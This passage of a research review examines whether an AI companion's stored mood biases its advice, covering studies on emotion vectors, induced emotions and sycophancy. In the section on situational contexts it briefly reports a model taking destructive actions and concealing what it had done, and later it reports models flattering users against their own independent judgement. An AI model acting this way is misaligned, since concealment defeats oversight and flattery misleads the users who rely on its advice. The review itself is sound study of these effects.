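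### A mood that the model reads again for each reply

The study's most important finding for a companion is that the model's neural activity showed no lasting emotional state of the assistant. The vectors track only the emotion relevant at each point in the text, so they don't keep a running record of how the assistant feels.

The model can still take earlier emotions into account. As it generates each token, it can use an operation called attention to retrieve intermediate results it computed for the earlier text. If the prompt describes the companion as downcast, the model can use that description when it reaches the question about the café, even if the "sad" vector was inactive in between. Sofroniew and colleagues think a model could keep track of a character's emotional state this way.

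A carried state therefore works more like a note than a human mood. A person's low mood can last without reminders, but a companion's mood affects Tuesday's advice only because the app includes it in Tuesday's prompt, as it must for every later reply. If the app drops the note, the mood can continue only through other text, such as gloomy replies earlier in the conversation. The note may also affect only some of what the model writes. For example, the word "downcast" might affect its greeting but not its estimate of the café's chances.

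Evidence from open models fits this account. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained small classifiers to recognise emotions from the internal activity of Qwen and LLaMA models. Simple instructions in the prompt shifted the emotional signal, and the tone of an opening passage remained detectable for hundreds of tokens, long enough to cover a typical answer about the café. But a classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so the signal's presence doesn't show that it affects the answer.

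Glover's experiment allows a rough comparison between written text and saved emotion vectors added directly to a small model's activity. The model continued a story set on a quiet street after sunset, and another model rated how threatening the continuation was, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 3.45 with no memory of earlier danger, 4.88 with a saved emotion vector alone, 6.60 with a written account of the danger alone, and 7.33 with both. The written account included facts about robbery and injury, so its score doesn't measure mood alone. Still, text had the larger effect here, and ordinary companion apps work through text.

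### Results from open models

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) looked for the same emotion vectors in two small models that anyone can download, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, the main difference among the vectors corresponded to valence. Its correlation with human ratings reached 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

Arousal was much less consistent. Its correlation with human ratings was never above 0.21 with stories by Apertus, but reached 0.45 with stories by Gemma. Valence was strong in Gemma's early layers and then faded, while in Apertus it emerged about halfway through the layers. Anyone monitoring a companion's mood from its internal layers would therefore have to find the right layers for each model.

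*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports a fuller replication on Gemma 2 27B, a base model trained to predict text but not to play an assistant. Hollowell used 205,200 new stories, as many as the original study, and found a correlation of 0.72 for valence. The result supports Sofroniew and colleagues' view that the vectors come mainly from learning to predict human writing. If so, companions built on very different models may share similar emotion representations, whatever character their developers give them.

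Hollowell also found that much of this structure was already present in the model's representations of individual words, before any layer had processed them in context. At that stage, valence correlated with human ratings at 0.48, but arousal at only 0.18. Some of the similarity to human emotion may therefore reflect only how people use emotion words.

Neither replication tested whether the vectors affect what the models do. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simple kind of judgement in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* They removed the directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen models and asked the models whether tweets were positive or negative. As a control, they also removed random directions, matched for the size of the change. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and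 by 1.1 points more in the larger. On sentences from film reviews, the differences were below 0.7 points and not statistically significant.

These small losses suggest that the models relied a little on the emotion directions but had other ways to recognise a positive tweet. Khan and colleagues also warn that the directions may carry general information about sentiment rather than anything specific to emotion. And emotion is relevant to recognising a tweet's sentiment, so this task can't show whether an irrelevant mood changes a judgement.

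### Emotions, concepts or situations

Researchers disagree about what the vectors represent. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* argues that they are abstract representations of emotion concepts, not emotions. In people, the same emotion produces different patterns of brain activity on different occasions, so a single consistent vector for fear looks more like knowledge of what fear means. On this view, the vectors influence a model's output just as any other feature of the context does.

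If a line in the prompt activates the concept of sadness, and this lowers the companion's estimate of the café's chances, the user gets worse advice whether or not the companion has an emotion. But the criticism is a reason not to assume that a "sad" companion will also think more slowly or carefully, as sad people sometimes do.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes that models may represent situations, such as running out of options or being watched. People often describe situations in emotional language, so a vector made from stories about desperate characters would partly capture the situation of having no options left. Steering with the vector would then work because it suggests that situation to the model.

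Peiris draws on Anthropic's report about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more common and negative ones made them less common. A vector for a perfectionist personality, which isn't an emotion, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia. Peiris suggests both put the model in a situation that calls for care. The task preferences of Anthropic's models also correlated more consistently with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) than with valence (−0.14 to 0.22). This makes it less certain that the "blissful" and "hostile" results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply to other models.

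Peiris also objects that the emotional explanation is hard to refute, because a different emotion can account for each new result. Explanations based on situations have the same problem, since almost any change in a model's behaviour can be described as a response to a new situation. Peiris therefore proposes a test that could favour either explanation. It uses episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done, which Anthropic analysed with another method that found internal features for concealment. If the emotion vectors stay flat while those features are active, the vectors fail to capture something that matters for behaviour.

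The dispute affects how designers should describe a companion's mood in its prompt. Suppose one prompt says the companion is low because it has rained all day, and another says it is low because nothing has worked out lately. If the emotion drives the judgement, both prompts should lower the companion's estimate of the café's odds by about the same amount, provided they activate the "sad" vector equally. If the situation drives it, the second prompt should lower the estimate more, because it describes plans failing.

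## What experiments on language models have found

Experiments on emotion and judgement in language models have had mixed results, partly because they differ in whose emotion they vary. Some researchers give an emotion to the model, which most closely matches a companion's lasting emotional state. Others give it to the user, or to a character whose behaviour the model has to judge. A user's frightened tone may be a clue to something about the café, such as a debt the user hasn't mentioned, but the companion's own fear gives no such clue.

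### Inducing anxiety

In an early experiment, *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (2023), researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write about something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or a fact it knew. They then put this text before new tasks, intending the emotion to be the model's own.

In one task, the model chose repeatedly between two slot machines. It won more after reading happy texts than after anxious or neutral ones, and its results after those two didn't differ significantly. In another task, it answered questions about situations without being given enough information to know the answer. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab on Uber and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that it can't be determined, and "the grandfather" is a biased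 answer. Happy and anxious texts both led to more biased answers than neutral texts, and anxious texts had the larger effect.

Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) revised the same study as *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*. They tested twelve models and kept the six that answered an anxiety questionnaire consistently. They also added texts that varied in how anxious they were, from "a little anxious" to "very anxious". An anxious text roughly doubled the odds of a biased answer compared with no text, but so did a neutral one, such as a paragraph on the invention of the chocolate chip cookie. These estimates adjust for the anxiety questionnaire score associated with each text, and biased answers became somewhat more likely as that score rose. Much of the increase may therefore have come from adding a paragraph of any kind.

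All six models tested are now old. Two of them, GPT-4 and Claude-1, didn't show the link between anxiety score and bias. OpenAI has said that GPT-4's training data accidentally included the bias questions, so that model may have learned the answers. Another model, Falcon, gave biased answers to 95 per cent of the questions with no added text, which left little room for anxiety to increase its bias.

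The neutral texts matter for testing companions because a difference between a companion with a mood line in its prompt and one without might come from the extra words. A state-swap test avoids this problem if both versions contain a mood line of similar length.

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 a narrator's first-person accounts of traumatic events, about 300 words long, and then a questionnaire about the model's own "current state". Its anxiety score, on a scale from 20 to 80, averaged 30.8 with no added text and 67.8 after the traumatic accounts. An account of military trauma raised the average most, to 77.2. When the researchers added a relaxation exercise after the traumatic account, the average fell to 44.4.

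The relaxation exercise may have fallen short because the traumatic account was still in the prompt. A companion app could remove a low mood completely by deleting the text that caused it. Ben-Zion and colleagues tested only one model and measured only its answers to the questionnaire. A model that reads about an ambush and then rates the statement "I am tense" may just be continuing in the same tone, and its judgement on other matters, such as a café's chances of success, might not have changed.

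### A character's emotion and a moral verdict

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, scored models' judgements, but they varied the emotion of the person being judged rather than the model's own. They took 4,678 morally disputed situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. For each situation, GPT-5.1 chose a positive and a negative emotion and added each to a separate version of the description. In one example, the narrator buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other.

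Seven models rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 7. The table shows the average change from the version with no emotion, and the gap between the positive and negative versions.

| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 2.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 0.92 |
| GPT-oss-20b | +0.79 | +0.12 | 0.67 |
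| Qwen3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.05 |

Smaller models were generally more affected. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model had the smaller gap. These comparisons are the most useful because models from the same family have more in common than models from different companies.

Some emotions had the opposite effect to most others of the same valence. Remorse often made an action more acceptable, presumably because a remorseful person recognises having done wrong. Relief could make an action less acceptable, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator expected to get into trouble. With these two emotions excluded, negative emotions made actions less acceptable on average for all seven models, although the effect for GPT-oss-20b was only −0.04.

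Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four. Two claims in each group are reasonable, such as expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner on an anniversary, and two are unreasonable, such as expecting it after cheating on him. Adding a negative emotion reversed which pair was rated higher on average in 20 per cent of groups for Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 3 per cent for GPT-5.1. Reversals in either direction were counted, so in some groups the emotion may have corrected a mistake.

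The remorse result also shows why this experiment provides little evidence about incidental mood. An emotion can reveal a person's motives, especially in the versions that say the narrator acted "out of" it, so taking it into account can be good judgement. In the café case, the equivalent would be a user who says they are leaving their job out of anger at their boss, which is relevant to whether they should leave.

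Another weakness is that the researchers showed the model all three versions together and told it to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added". This comes close to telling the model what they hoped to find. If the model had seen each version separately, it might have given much the same rating whatever the emotion.

Saim and Jiang asked four people to rate 100 of the situations. Their average rating was 3.82 with no emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the models' pattern, but four people are too few to establish that. The raters were also judging someone else's emotion, so their ratings don't show whether their own moods affected them.

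### The user's emotion

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise in front of questions from six standard tests. They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy usually changed very little. It was especially stable in school mathematics and medicine, and varied more in tasks about social situations.

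In the medical test, stronger wording such as "I am extremely sad" changed accuracy only slightly more than "I am sad". Sentences written by graduate students had much the same effect as sentences written by a model, although the researchers checked this with only one model and 219 questions.

But accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, if the changes cancel out. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. This gave more reliable gains than using the same emotion throughout, so the best emotion seems to depend on the question.

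A medical question also has a right answer, which the model may have learned in training. Nobody knows whether the café will survive, and a model can only guess why the sister is silent. The social tasks are more like these two questions, and Zhao and colleagues saw the most variation on those tasks.

*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested how GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro advised patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm. Some patients were anxious that it would burst and others about the treatment. GPT-5.4 hedged less with patients who feared a rupture, and cited medical guidelines in 56 per cent of its replies to them, compared with 38 per cent for those who feared treatment. Claude's citations rose from 48 to 66 per cent.

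Gemini's tone changed the most. When patients feared a rupture, it opened with empathy in 85 per cent of replies and with its recommendation in 4.5 per cent. When they feared treatment, it opened with empathy in 40 per cent and with its recommendation in 30 per cent.

These figures describe how the models gave advice, not which treatment they recommended. The comparison is also between two fears about the decision itself, so some of the changes may be appropriate. Still, hedging and citing guidelines affect not only the tone of the advice but also how firmly a patient is likely to believe it.

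### Fear, anger and explicit reasoning

The largest effects come from *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), which induced emotions in models and tested them on tasks in which emotions are known to affect people. It induced the emotions either by telling the model in its prompt to simulate a feeling or by steering its internal activity. Most of the detailed results are for Qwen3-4B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers.

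In one task, Qwen3-4B chose between a sure sum of money and a gamble. Without an induced emotion, it almost always took whichever was worth more on average. When the prompt told it to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the gamble was. When told to be angry, it sometimes gambled even when the sure sum was worth more. Fear and anger shift people's choices in the same directions, but the size of the fear effect differs. Mild fear was enough to stop the model gambling, and softer wording didn't reliably weaken the effect. Steering changed its choices less, and it still gambled more when the odds were better.

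Tak and colleagues also estimated how fear changed the model's choices. Suppose that *S* is the sure sum and that the gamble pays *G* with probability *p*. In the standard equation they used, a person prefers the gamble when

w(p) · u(G) > u(S)

Here *u* is how much an amount of money is worth to the person, and *w* is how much weight they give to the stated probability. Someone who simply maximises average winnings has u(x) = x and w(p) = p, and the neutral model came close to this. The weight has the form

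w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α]

If α is 1, the weight given to a probability p is p^β. For example, if β is 1, a 50 per cent chance counts as 50 per cent. If β is 3, it counts as only 12.5 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance counts as about 73 per cent. When the prompt induced fear, even high probabilities got a low weight, but a model that refused nearly every gamble for any reason would produce such a curve.

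This suggests a second way that a companion's mood could affect its advice. The companion might put the café's chances at 50 per cent on both days, but on the low day advise against opening it as if the chances were much worse. A tester who compared only the estimates would miss this bias, so the tester should also ask whether the user ought to open the café.

Emotion changed several other judgements in the same direction as in people. Anger led the model to recommend harsher punishments, disgust made it condemn wrongdoing more, and sadness made it share more money and reject more unfair offers. But neither anger nor sadness reliably changed how much the model relied on stereotypes. When the prompt induced sadness, the model also became slightly more wary of gambles with unknown odds, whereas sadness tends to make people less wary of them.

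Models that reasoned explicitly before answering made more consistent choices. For example, if they preferred A to B and B to C, they were more likely to prefer A to C. But reasoning also made them more sensitive to induced emotion. On many tasks, inducing an emotion in a model that didn't reason first changed little except the style of its answers.

Tak and colleagues describe a model choosing between a sure $5 and a 10 per cent chance of $100. In its written reasoning, the model correctly calculates that the gamble is worth $10 on average, but declines it because the user wants it to show fear. It uses the emotion as a premise, in the form "because I feel X, I choose Y". This suggests that the model takes the prompt as an instruction to behave like someone who is afraid.

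A companion told "you feel downcast today" might do the same, noting that the accounts look fine but still giving gloomy advice. If so, a developer might prevent much of the bias by stating that the mood should affect only the companion's tone. Fang and colleagues propose a design rule that does this, but it is untested.

Qwen3-4B is a weak basis for conclusions about financial advice. Even without an induced emotion, it set lower prices for selling items than for buying them. It also set lower compensation for longer waits, which makes no economic sense, though a model twice its size didn't have this problem. Many of the tasks come from well-known psychology experiments, so the model may partly have been reproducing published results.

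### Learning from wins and losses

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, also induced emotion in the model, but found no stable average effect. They used the Iowa gambling task, in which a player draws cards from four decks and has to learn which ones make money over time. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 a draw but have small enough penalties to make a profit overall.

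The researchers asked each model to imagine a scene that would make it happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. In one angry scene, a friend loses a job to someone who had contributed nothing. They then started a conversation in which the user asks how the model is feeling and the model answers with the scene, and the game followed in the same conversation. Three people who read 80 of the scenes identified the intended emotion about 95 per cent of the time, which shows that the emotion was clear from the text but not that it affected the model.

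Ho and colleagues tested four models, ranging from 4 billion to about 20 billion parameters, each in three versions. One version was given a list of past results, another reasoned before each choice, and the third kept short notes on its strategy. The table shows how anger changed the score over the first 40 rounds. The score is the number of draws from good decks minus the number from bad ones.

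| Model | List of results | Reasoning | Strategy notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.00 | +1.67 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.78 | −3.44 | −0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −7.56 | +0.11 | −1.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.33 | −4.00 | −4.78 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Ho and colleagues also compared the money won and the scores in each half of the 40 rounds, for a total of 48 comparisons. Two were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce.

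However, nine of the twelve differences in the table are negative, and the average is about −2. Swapping one good draw for a bad one lowers the score by 2, so anger added about one bad choice in 40. With 18 runs per version, the tests were likely to detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Most well-supported mood effects in people are smaller. The experiment therefore makes a large, general effect of anger unlikely, but not a small one.

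Anger had clearer effects on how some models explored, but the direction varied. When shown a list of results, the two Qwen models tried fewer decks in the first ten rounds if angry (*d* of about −0.9 for both), while GPT-oss-20b and Llama tried slightly more. Anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier and GPT-oss-20b settle later. In the version with strategy notes, anger also made GPT-oss-20b more likely to stick with a bad start.

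These changes didn't consistently lead to worse choices later. Ho and colleagues also looked for these changes only after finding no general pattern. They had several models, versions and measures to choose from, so some striking differences could appear by chance. Testing the Qwen result again with new scenes would show whether it is real.

### Why the results differ

Model size can't fully explain why the results differ. Two studies, one by Saim and Jiang and the other by Ho and colleagues, tested GPT-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B. Both models gave clearly different ratings in the moral task depending on the narrator's emotion, but neither showed a reliable change in score in the gambling task. Llama-3.3-70B's ratings in the moral task differed by almost a full point between positive and negative emotions, yet Zhao and colleagues found little change in its accuracy.

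This may be partly because a rating can move from 4 to 5 with a slight change in the model's view, whereas the answer to a multiple-choice question changes only if the model comes to favour another option. An estimate of the café's chances is more like a rating, so emotional state could affect it more than the accuracy results suggest. But advice on whether to open the café is a choice between two options, and it might not change even if the estimate fell from 60 to 50 per cent.

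Feedback may matter as well. In the gambling task, the model saw the result of every choice, and after 40 rounds the conversation contained far more about the decks than about the angry scene. The moral task provided no feedback that could correct a first impression, and the café question doesn't either, because the user won't know for a year or two whether the advice was good.

GPT-3.5's results in slot machine games suggest that feedback doesn't always remove the effect of emotion. But each game lasted only ten rounds, which left less time to learn. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, the model also played 600 games for each kind of text, compared with 18 runs per version in the gambling task, so even a small effect could be statistically significant.

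More vivid text doesn't always have a larger effect. In Tak and colleagues' experiment, mild fear was enough to stop the model gambling, while in Zhao and colleagues' medical test the word "extremely" made little difference. How the emotion is introduced seems to matter more. Tak and colleagues told the model to simulate a feeling, Ho and colleagues inserted a scene as something the model had already said, and Zhao and colleagues had the user mention an emotion. Telling the model to simulate a feeling had the largest effects. The three studies used different tasks, however, so this explanation is only plausible until someone tests all three methods on the same task.

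If it is right, the wording of a companion's mood line could matter more than the mood score behind it. "You are feeling low and should respond accordingly" instructs the model to act low, while "Current mood: low" leaves more room for a normal answer, so two apps that store the same score of −0.6 could give quite different advice.

Larger models may still be less affected. The moral task supports this, and Tak and colleagues' most extreme results come from a small model. But they also found that reasoning increases sensitivity to emotion, and newer and larger models usually reason before answering. GPT-5.1's small gap in the moral task was measured when the emotion belonged to a character, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to a mood of its own.

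### From one prompt to a carried state

None of these experiments carried an emotional state over from one session to the next and then scored the model's judgement. The studies of Auri and similar companions carried a state over but didn't score judgement, so neither group directly measures the bias in the café case.

The difference could make a companion's mood have either a weaker or a stronger effect than the emotions in these experiments. The effect might be weaker because the induction texts were often 100 words or more and came just before the task, while a companion's mood may be a single word, such as "tired", among pages of instructions and memories about the user. That word may have little effect on advice about rent and savings.

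The effect of a companion's mood might be stronger because the app supplies the mood again for every reply, while the angry scene in the gambling task appeared only once and was followed by up to 100 rounds of results.

An experiment that sets the emotion once also can't show whether the companion's own replies deepen or lift a low mood before the next question.

The angry scene in the gambling task had nothing to do with the decks, but a companion's low mood may come from something relevant to its advice, such as Monday's talk about the café's accounts. If the companion's memory of that talk is still in the prompt, a tester has to change the mood without changing the memory to isolate the mood's effect.

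Ho and colleagues propose adding, removing or weakening emotional memories after particular wins and losses, to see which of them affect later choices. A simpler change would be to repeat the angry scene before every round, as a companion app repeats a mood. If the models then played worse, the original result would probably mean that the scene had lost its influence as the game went on. If they played just as well, anger probably has little effect on this kind of decision.

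## Which human findings carry over to a language model and which do not

Forgas's affect infusion model predicts when mood will influence a judgement, but its predictions depend on people getting tired, holding settled opinions, wanting to feel better and sometimes mistaking where a feeling came from. If an AI companion lacks one of these traits, the prediction that depends on it may fail, even if the companion's mood does change its advice.

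| What the theory assumes about people | Nearest counterpart in a companion | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| They have limited capacity and save effort | Some models stop reasoning long before they reach their limit | Partly |
| Settled opinions resist mood | Explicit rules and well-learned answers resist emotional text | Mostly |
| Goals can keep mood out, including the wish to feel better | Models tend to support the user, but gain nothing from a better mood of their own | Partly |
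| They can mistake the source of a feeling | The prompt names the mood, though often not its cause | Hardly |
| Sadness makes them attend more closely to detail | Models told to feel sad show no clear sign of this | Not so far |
| Moods fade | The stored value fades only if the software moves it back towards neutral | Only by design |

### Effort and settled answers

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave reasoning models from four developers a series of managerial decisions under three limits on reasoning, the highest being 8,192 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 tokens on average under the highest limit. It may have stopped there because it had reached an answer, not to save effort. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens under all three limits because the service that relayed the requests turned each limit into the same effort setting.

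Forgas uses the time people take to reach a judgement as a clue to their strategy, but a companion's quick answer about the café may show only how its developers configured the app.

The human findings on settled answers have a closer counterpart in research on language models. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested eight models on healthcare, finance and education decisions governed by explicit rules. In one case, a mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672 and the rule required 680. Some versions added a vivid story of hardship, and others added an equally long passage on something neutral, such as a botanical garden.

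The story made almost no difference to the decisions. The effect was 0.003 on Cohen's *h*, which measures the gap between two proportions, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 for people in similar situations. Near an approval rate of 50 per cent, 0.3 is about 15 percentage points and 0.003 is about 0.15 points. The models usually changed their decision when the credit score changed, so they weren't simply rigid. The effect was also negligible when the models weren't told to ignore the story.

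But the emotion was the applicant's, and a rule in a prompt is more like a regulation than a settled opinion. A companion's mood should matter little when the user asks whether the lease allows a rent increase. It may matter more when the user asks whether the café will survive or why the sister is silent, because no such rule decides those questions.

### A tendency to support the user

A sad person may turn to cheerful memories because sadness is unpleasant. Zare argues that a language model has no body to regulate, so whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant does not in itself matter to it. If so, a companion with a mood of −0.6 would gain nothing by recalling the user's successes. It might still recall them if its developers had programmed it to, or if it reproduced the way people cope with sadness.

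Models do tend to support the user, and this tendency works like a goal. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compared how strongly six commercial models endorsed premature decisions when the user was neutral or distressed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the average score was 27.9 for neutral users and 41.8 for distressed ones. Under mood congruence, the score should have fallen, because a gloomy conversation would make a plan look worse. Gemini Pro's score rose by 25 points, while Claude Opus's fell by about 2, a change that wasn't statistically significant.

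*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares a model's reply to a user with its independent judgement of the same case. The cases were posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. All seven models sometimes cleared users they had independently judged to be in the wrong, and did so more often when the user expressed an emotion.

Both studies varied the user's emotion, so testers need to keep the user's messages identical to isolate the effect of the companion's mood. The model's tendency to support users could also hide the effect of a low mood. If a distressed user asks about the café, the model may encourage them even though its prompt describes it as downcast.

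Training as an assistant may keep a model near one disposition whatever its stored state. In that case, its estimate for the café would barely differ between stored moods of −0.6 and +0.6, but both estimates might be too high. A state-swap test can't detect this fixed bias because it only compares one mood with another. *OptimismBench* (2026) tests for a fixed bias in models' forecasts. One of its tests adds a warning that AI systems are often too optimistic and asks the model to correct for this. If the bias persists, the wording of the prompt probably isn't its main cause.

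### A feeling that comes with a label

Schwarz's explanation of mood effects requires a feeling whose source is unclear. A companion has no unlabelled feeling to misread, because its prompt includes a line like "you feel downcast today".

Tak and colleagues point out that emotions affect people more when their source isn't obvious, whereas a prompt makes the source explicit. Models may show the reverse pattern. An instruction to simulate fear affected them more than the scenes Ho and colleagues used, which never named the emotion, though the tasks were different.

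However, the label often leaves out the cause. A companion told only that it feels downcast could conclude that something about the café plan is troubling it. This would resemble the human mistake, but the companion would be drawing a wrong inference from text instead of misreading a feeling.

### Attention to detail, and fading

A low mood sometimes makes people more careful, but models show little sign of this. De Vries, Holland and Witteman found that happy people's winnings in a card game rose sharply early on, apparently because they followed their instincts. Sad people deliberated more, and their winnings rose more gradually. Ho and colleagues later gave the same game to models, and on average emotion made no such difference to them.

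Tak and colleagues found a similar gap between people and a model. Sad people give more to welfare recipients than angry people do, but this difference disappears when people are doing another mental task at the same time. The difference therefore seems to depend on how deeply they think. Prompted sadness and anger produced no reliable difference in Qwen3-4B's decisions about welfare. They also didn't change its use of stereotypes, possibly because the model reasoned in writing in every condition, so sadness could do little to make it more careful.

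A downcast companion may therefore be gloomier about the café without being any more likely to notice that the accounts leave out repairs.

Fading is entirely up to the developers, because only the software can weaken a state that it stores outside the model, as Subaharan's does.

### Imitation as an explanation

A companion that gives gloomy advice may be imitating the gloomy people described in its training data, which probably includes decades of research on mood as well as fiction. Saim and Jiang suggest that models learn associations between emotions and moral judgements from such data, without reasoning about emotion.

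Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily models copy a bias they have just read about. The bias was loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. GPT-4o accepted or rejected a series of coin tosses that paid $6 on tails and cost between $2 and $10 on heads. The researchers used its choices to estimate λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, where 1 means no loss aversion.

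GPT-4o's loss aversion coefficient, λ, was 1.09 when it had nothing to read first. It rose to 1.79 after the model read the abstract of a paper that reported a λ of 1.96 in people, and the paper's full text raised it to 1.52. The model would risk about $5.50 to win $6 at a λ of 1.09, but only about $3.35 at 1.79. After an abstract that reported very weak loss aversion in people, its λ was 1.04. Qwen2.5-72B changed much less, from 1.05 after the abstract reporting weak loss aversion to 1.17 after the one reporting strong loss aversion.

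The models copied the behaviour even when it was poor evidence. In another experiment, they read about the gambling choices of either 43 or 10,583 people, and the size of the group made no significant difference. In a third, they read that two currencies had equal value and that people preferred 28 units of one to 26 units of the other. That choice doesn't show which currency people like, since 28 units are worth more. GPT-4o inferred a preference for the chosen currency every time, and both models then favoured it.

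The prompt weakens the result with the abstracts, because it told the models to answer using only the information provided, which is close to telling them to follow the abstract. A companion that has only seen research on sadness in training has no such instruction. The models also copied people less when doing so lowered their expected winnings. When people really did prefer one currency, 37.5 per cent of runs followed that preference if it left the expected winnings unchanged, but only 17 per cent did if it halved them.

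Disgust made Tak and colleagues' model condemn wrongdoing more. This effect is well known from published papers but barely detectable in people, which is another sign that the model may be imitating the papers.

Imitating a mood still biases advice. A user who gives up a good café because the companion was playing a downcast character loses as much as if the companion had truly been sad. But whether the mood is imitated matters for predicting the bias, because a model that imitates will follow what people have written about mood, even where they were wrong.

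A tester could use this by adding a made-up abstract reporting that sad people are too optimistic about new businesses. If the downcast companion then gives the café better odds, it is following what it reads about sadness. People seem to resist this kind of suggestion, as they did in Alexander and Guenther's memory experiment.

### Rival predictions for the state-swap test

Let J(q, s) be the companion's average judgement on question q when its stored valence is s, scored so that a higher number is more favourable. For the café, J is the chance of survival. For the sister, it is the chance that her silence is harmless. Over n questions, the bias is

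B = (1/n) Σ [J(q, +0.6) − J(q, −0.6)]

A positive B means judgements lean towards the mood. But B can be zero even if every judgement changes, because a rise on one question can cancel a fall on another. Kraishan uses a similar paired score and reports both its direction and its size. Random variation between replies inflates the average size, so the tester should compare it with the difference between two sets of replies given in the same state.

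To remove tone, the tester can extract the estimate, the recommendation and the reasons on each side, then restate them in neutral language that doesn't mention the companion's mood. Whoever scores the result shouldn't know which mood produced it. Adding a third version of the prompt, with no mood, shows whether most of the bias comes from one of the two moods.

Three accounts of what a stored mood does lead to different expectations:

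| Comparison | Affect infusion model | Imitation | Tone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or familiar question | Larger bias on ambiguous questions | Larger bias wherever writing links the mood to that judgement, even on familiar questions | No bias on either |
| Short or long reasoning | Longer constructive reasoning increases bias, though mood can also serve as a shortcut in quick answers | Depends on whether the reasoning plays up the mood | No bias with either |
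| Naming the mood's irrelevant cause | Less bias in quick answers, with less change in long ones | Depends on how writing portrays people who know why they are sad | No bias either way |

The affect infusion model's most distinctive prediction is that naming the cause of a mood should help most with quick answers, in which people are more likely to rely on the feeling itself than on the memories it brings to mind.

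### Ambiguous and familiar questions

A tester could ask the companion what share of all new cafés survive two years, which it may know from training, and then ask whether the user's café will, which requires a new judgement. According to the affect infusion model, mood should affect the second answer more.

Chun and Elkins's results fit this prediction, because emotional stories had almost no effect when a rule settled the matter. But the alternatives also predict this. A model imitating a loan officer would apply the rule too, and if emotion changed only the model's tone, its decision would stay the same.

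Saim and Jiang's data give a more direct comparison, and it mostly contradicts the theory. According to the theory, emotion should affect ratings of their disputed situations more than ratings of their claims about what people deserve, which have clear right answers. But in five of the seven models, the gap between ratings with positive and negative emotions was larger for the clear claims. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 2.06 points on the seven-point scale for the clear claims and 1.44 for the disputed situations. For GPT-5.1, the gaps were 0.51 and 0.36.

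The two sets of questions differ in other ways, and the clear claims came from a set designed to be hard for models. The emotion was also the narrator's, not the model's. The comparison therefore doesn't refute the prediction for a companion's own mood, but it gives no reason to assume that ambiguity increases the bias in models as it did in Forgas's experiments.

### Short and long reasoning

Kraishan tested six well-known biases unrelated to mood, such as anchoring. Models that reasoned were no less biased than similar models that didn't, and no model's bias reliably shrank as it reasoned for longer. Letting a companion think longer isn't a dependable way to correct any effect mood has on its advice.

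Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made the effects of induced emotion larger. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*. They steered 23 small models towards six emotions in strategic games that involved choices such as whether to cooperate or accept an unfair offer. In 18 of the models, choices moved further from the neutral answer when the model wrote out its reasoning. In Qwen3, they also moved further as the reasoning became longer.

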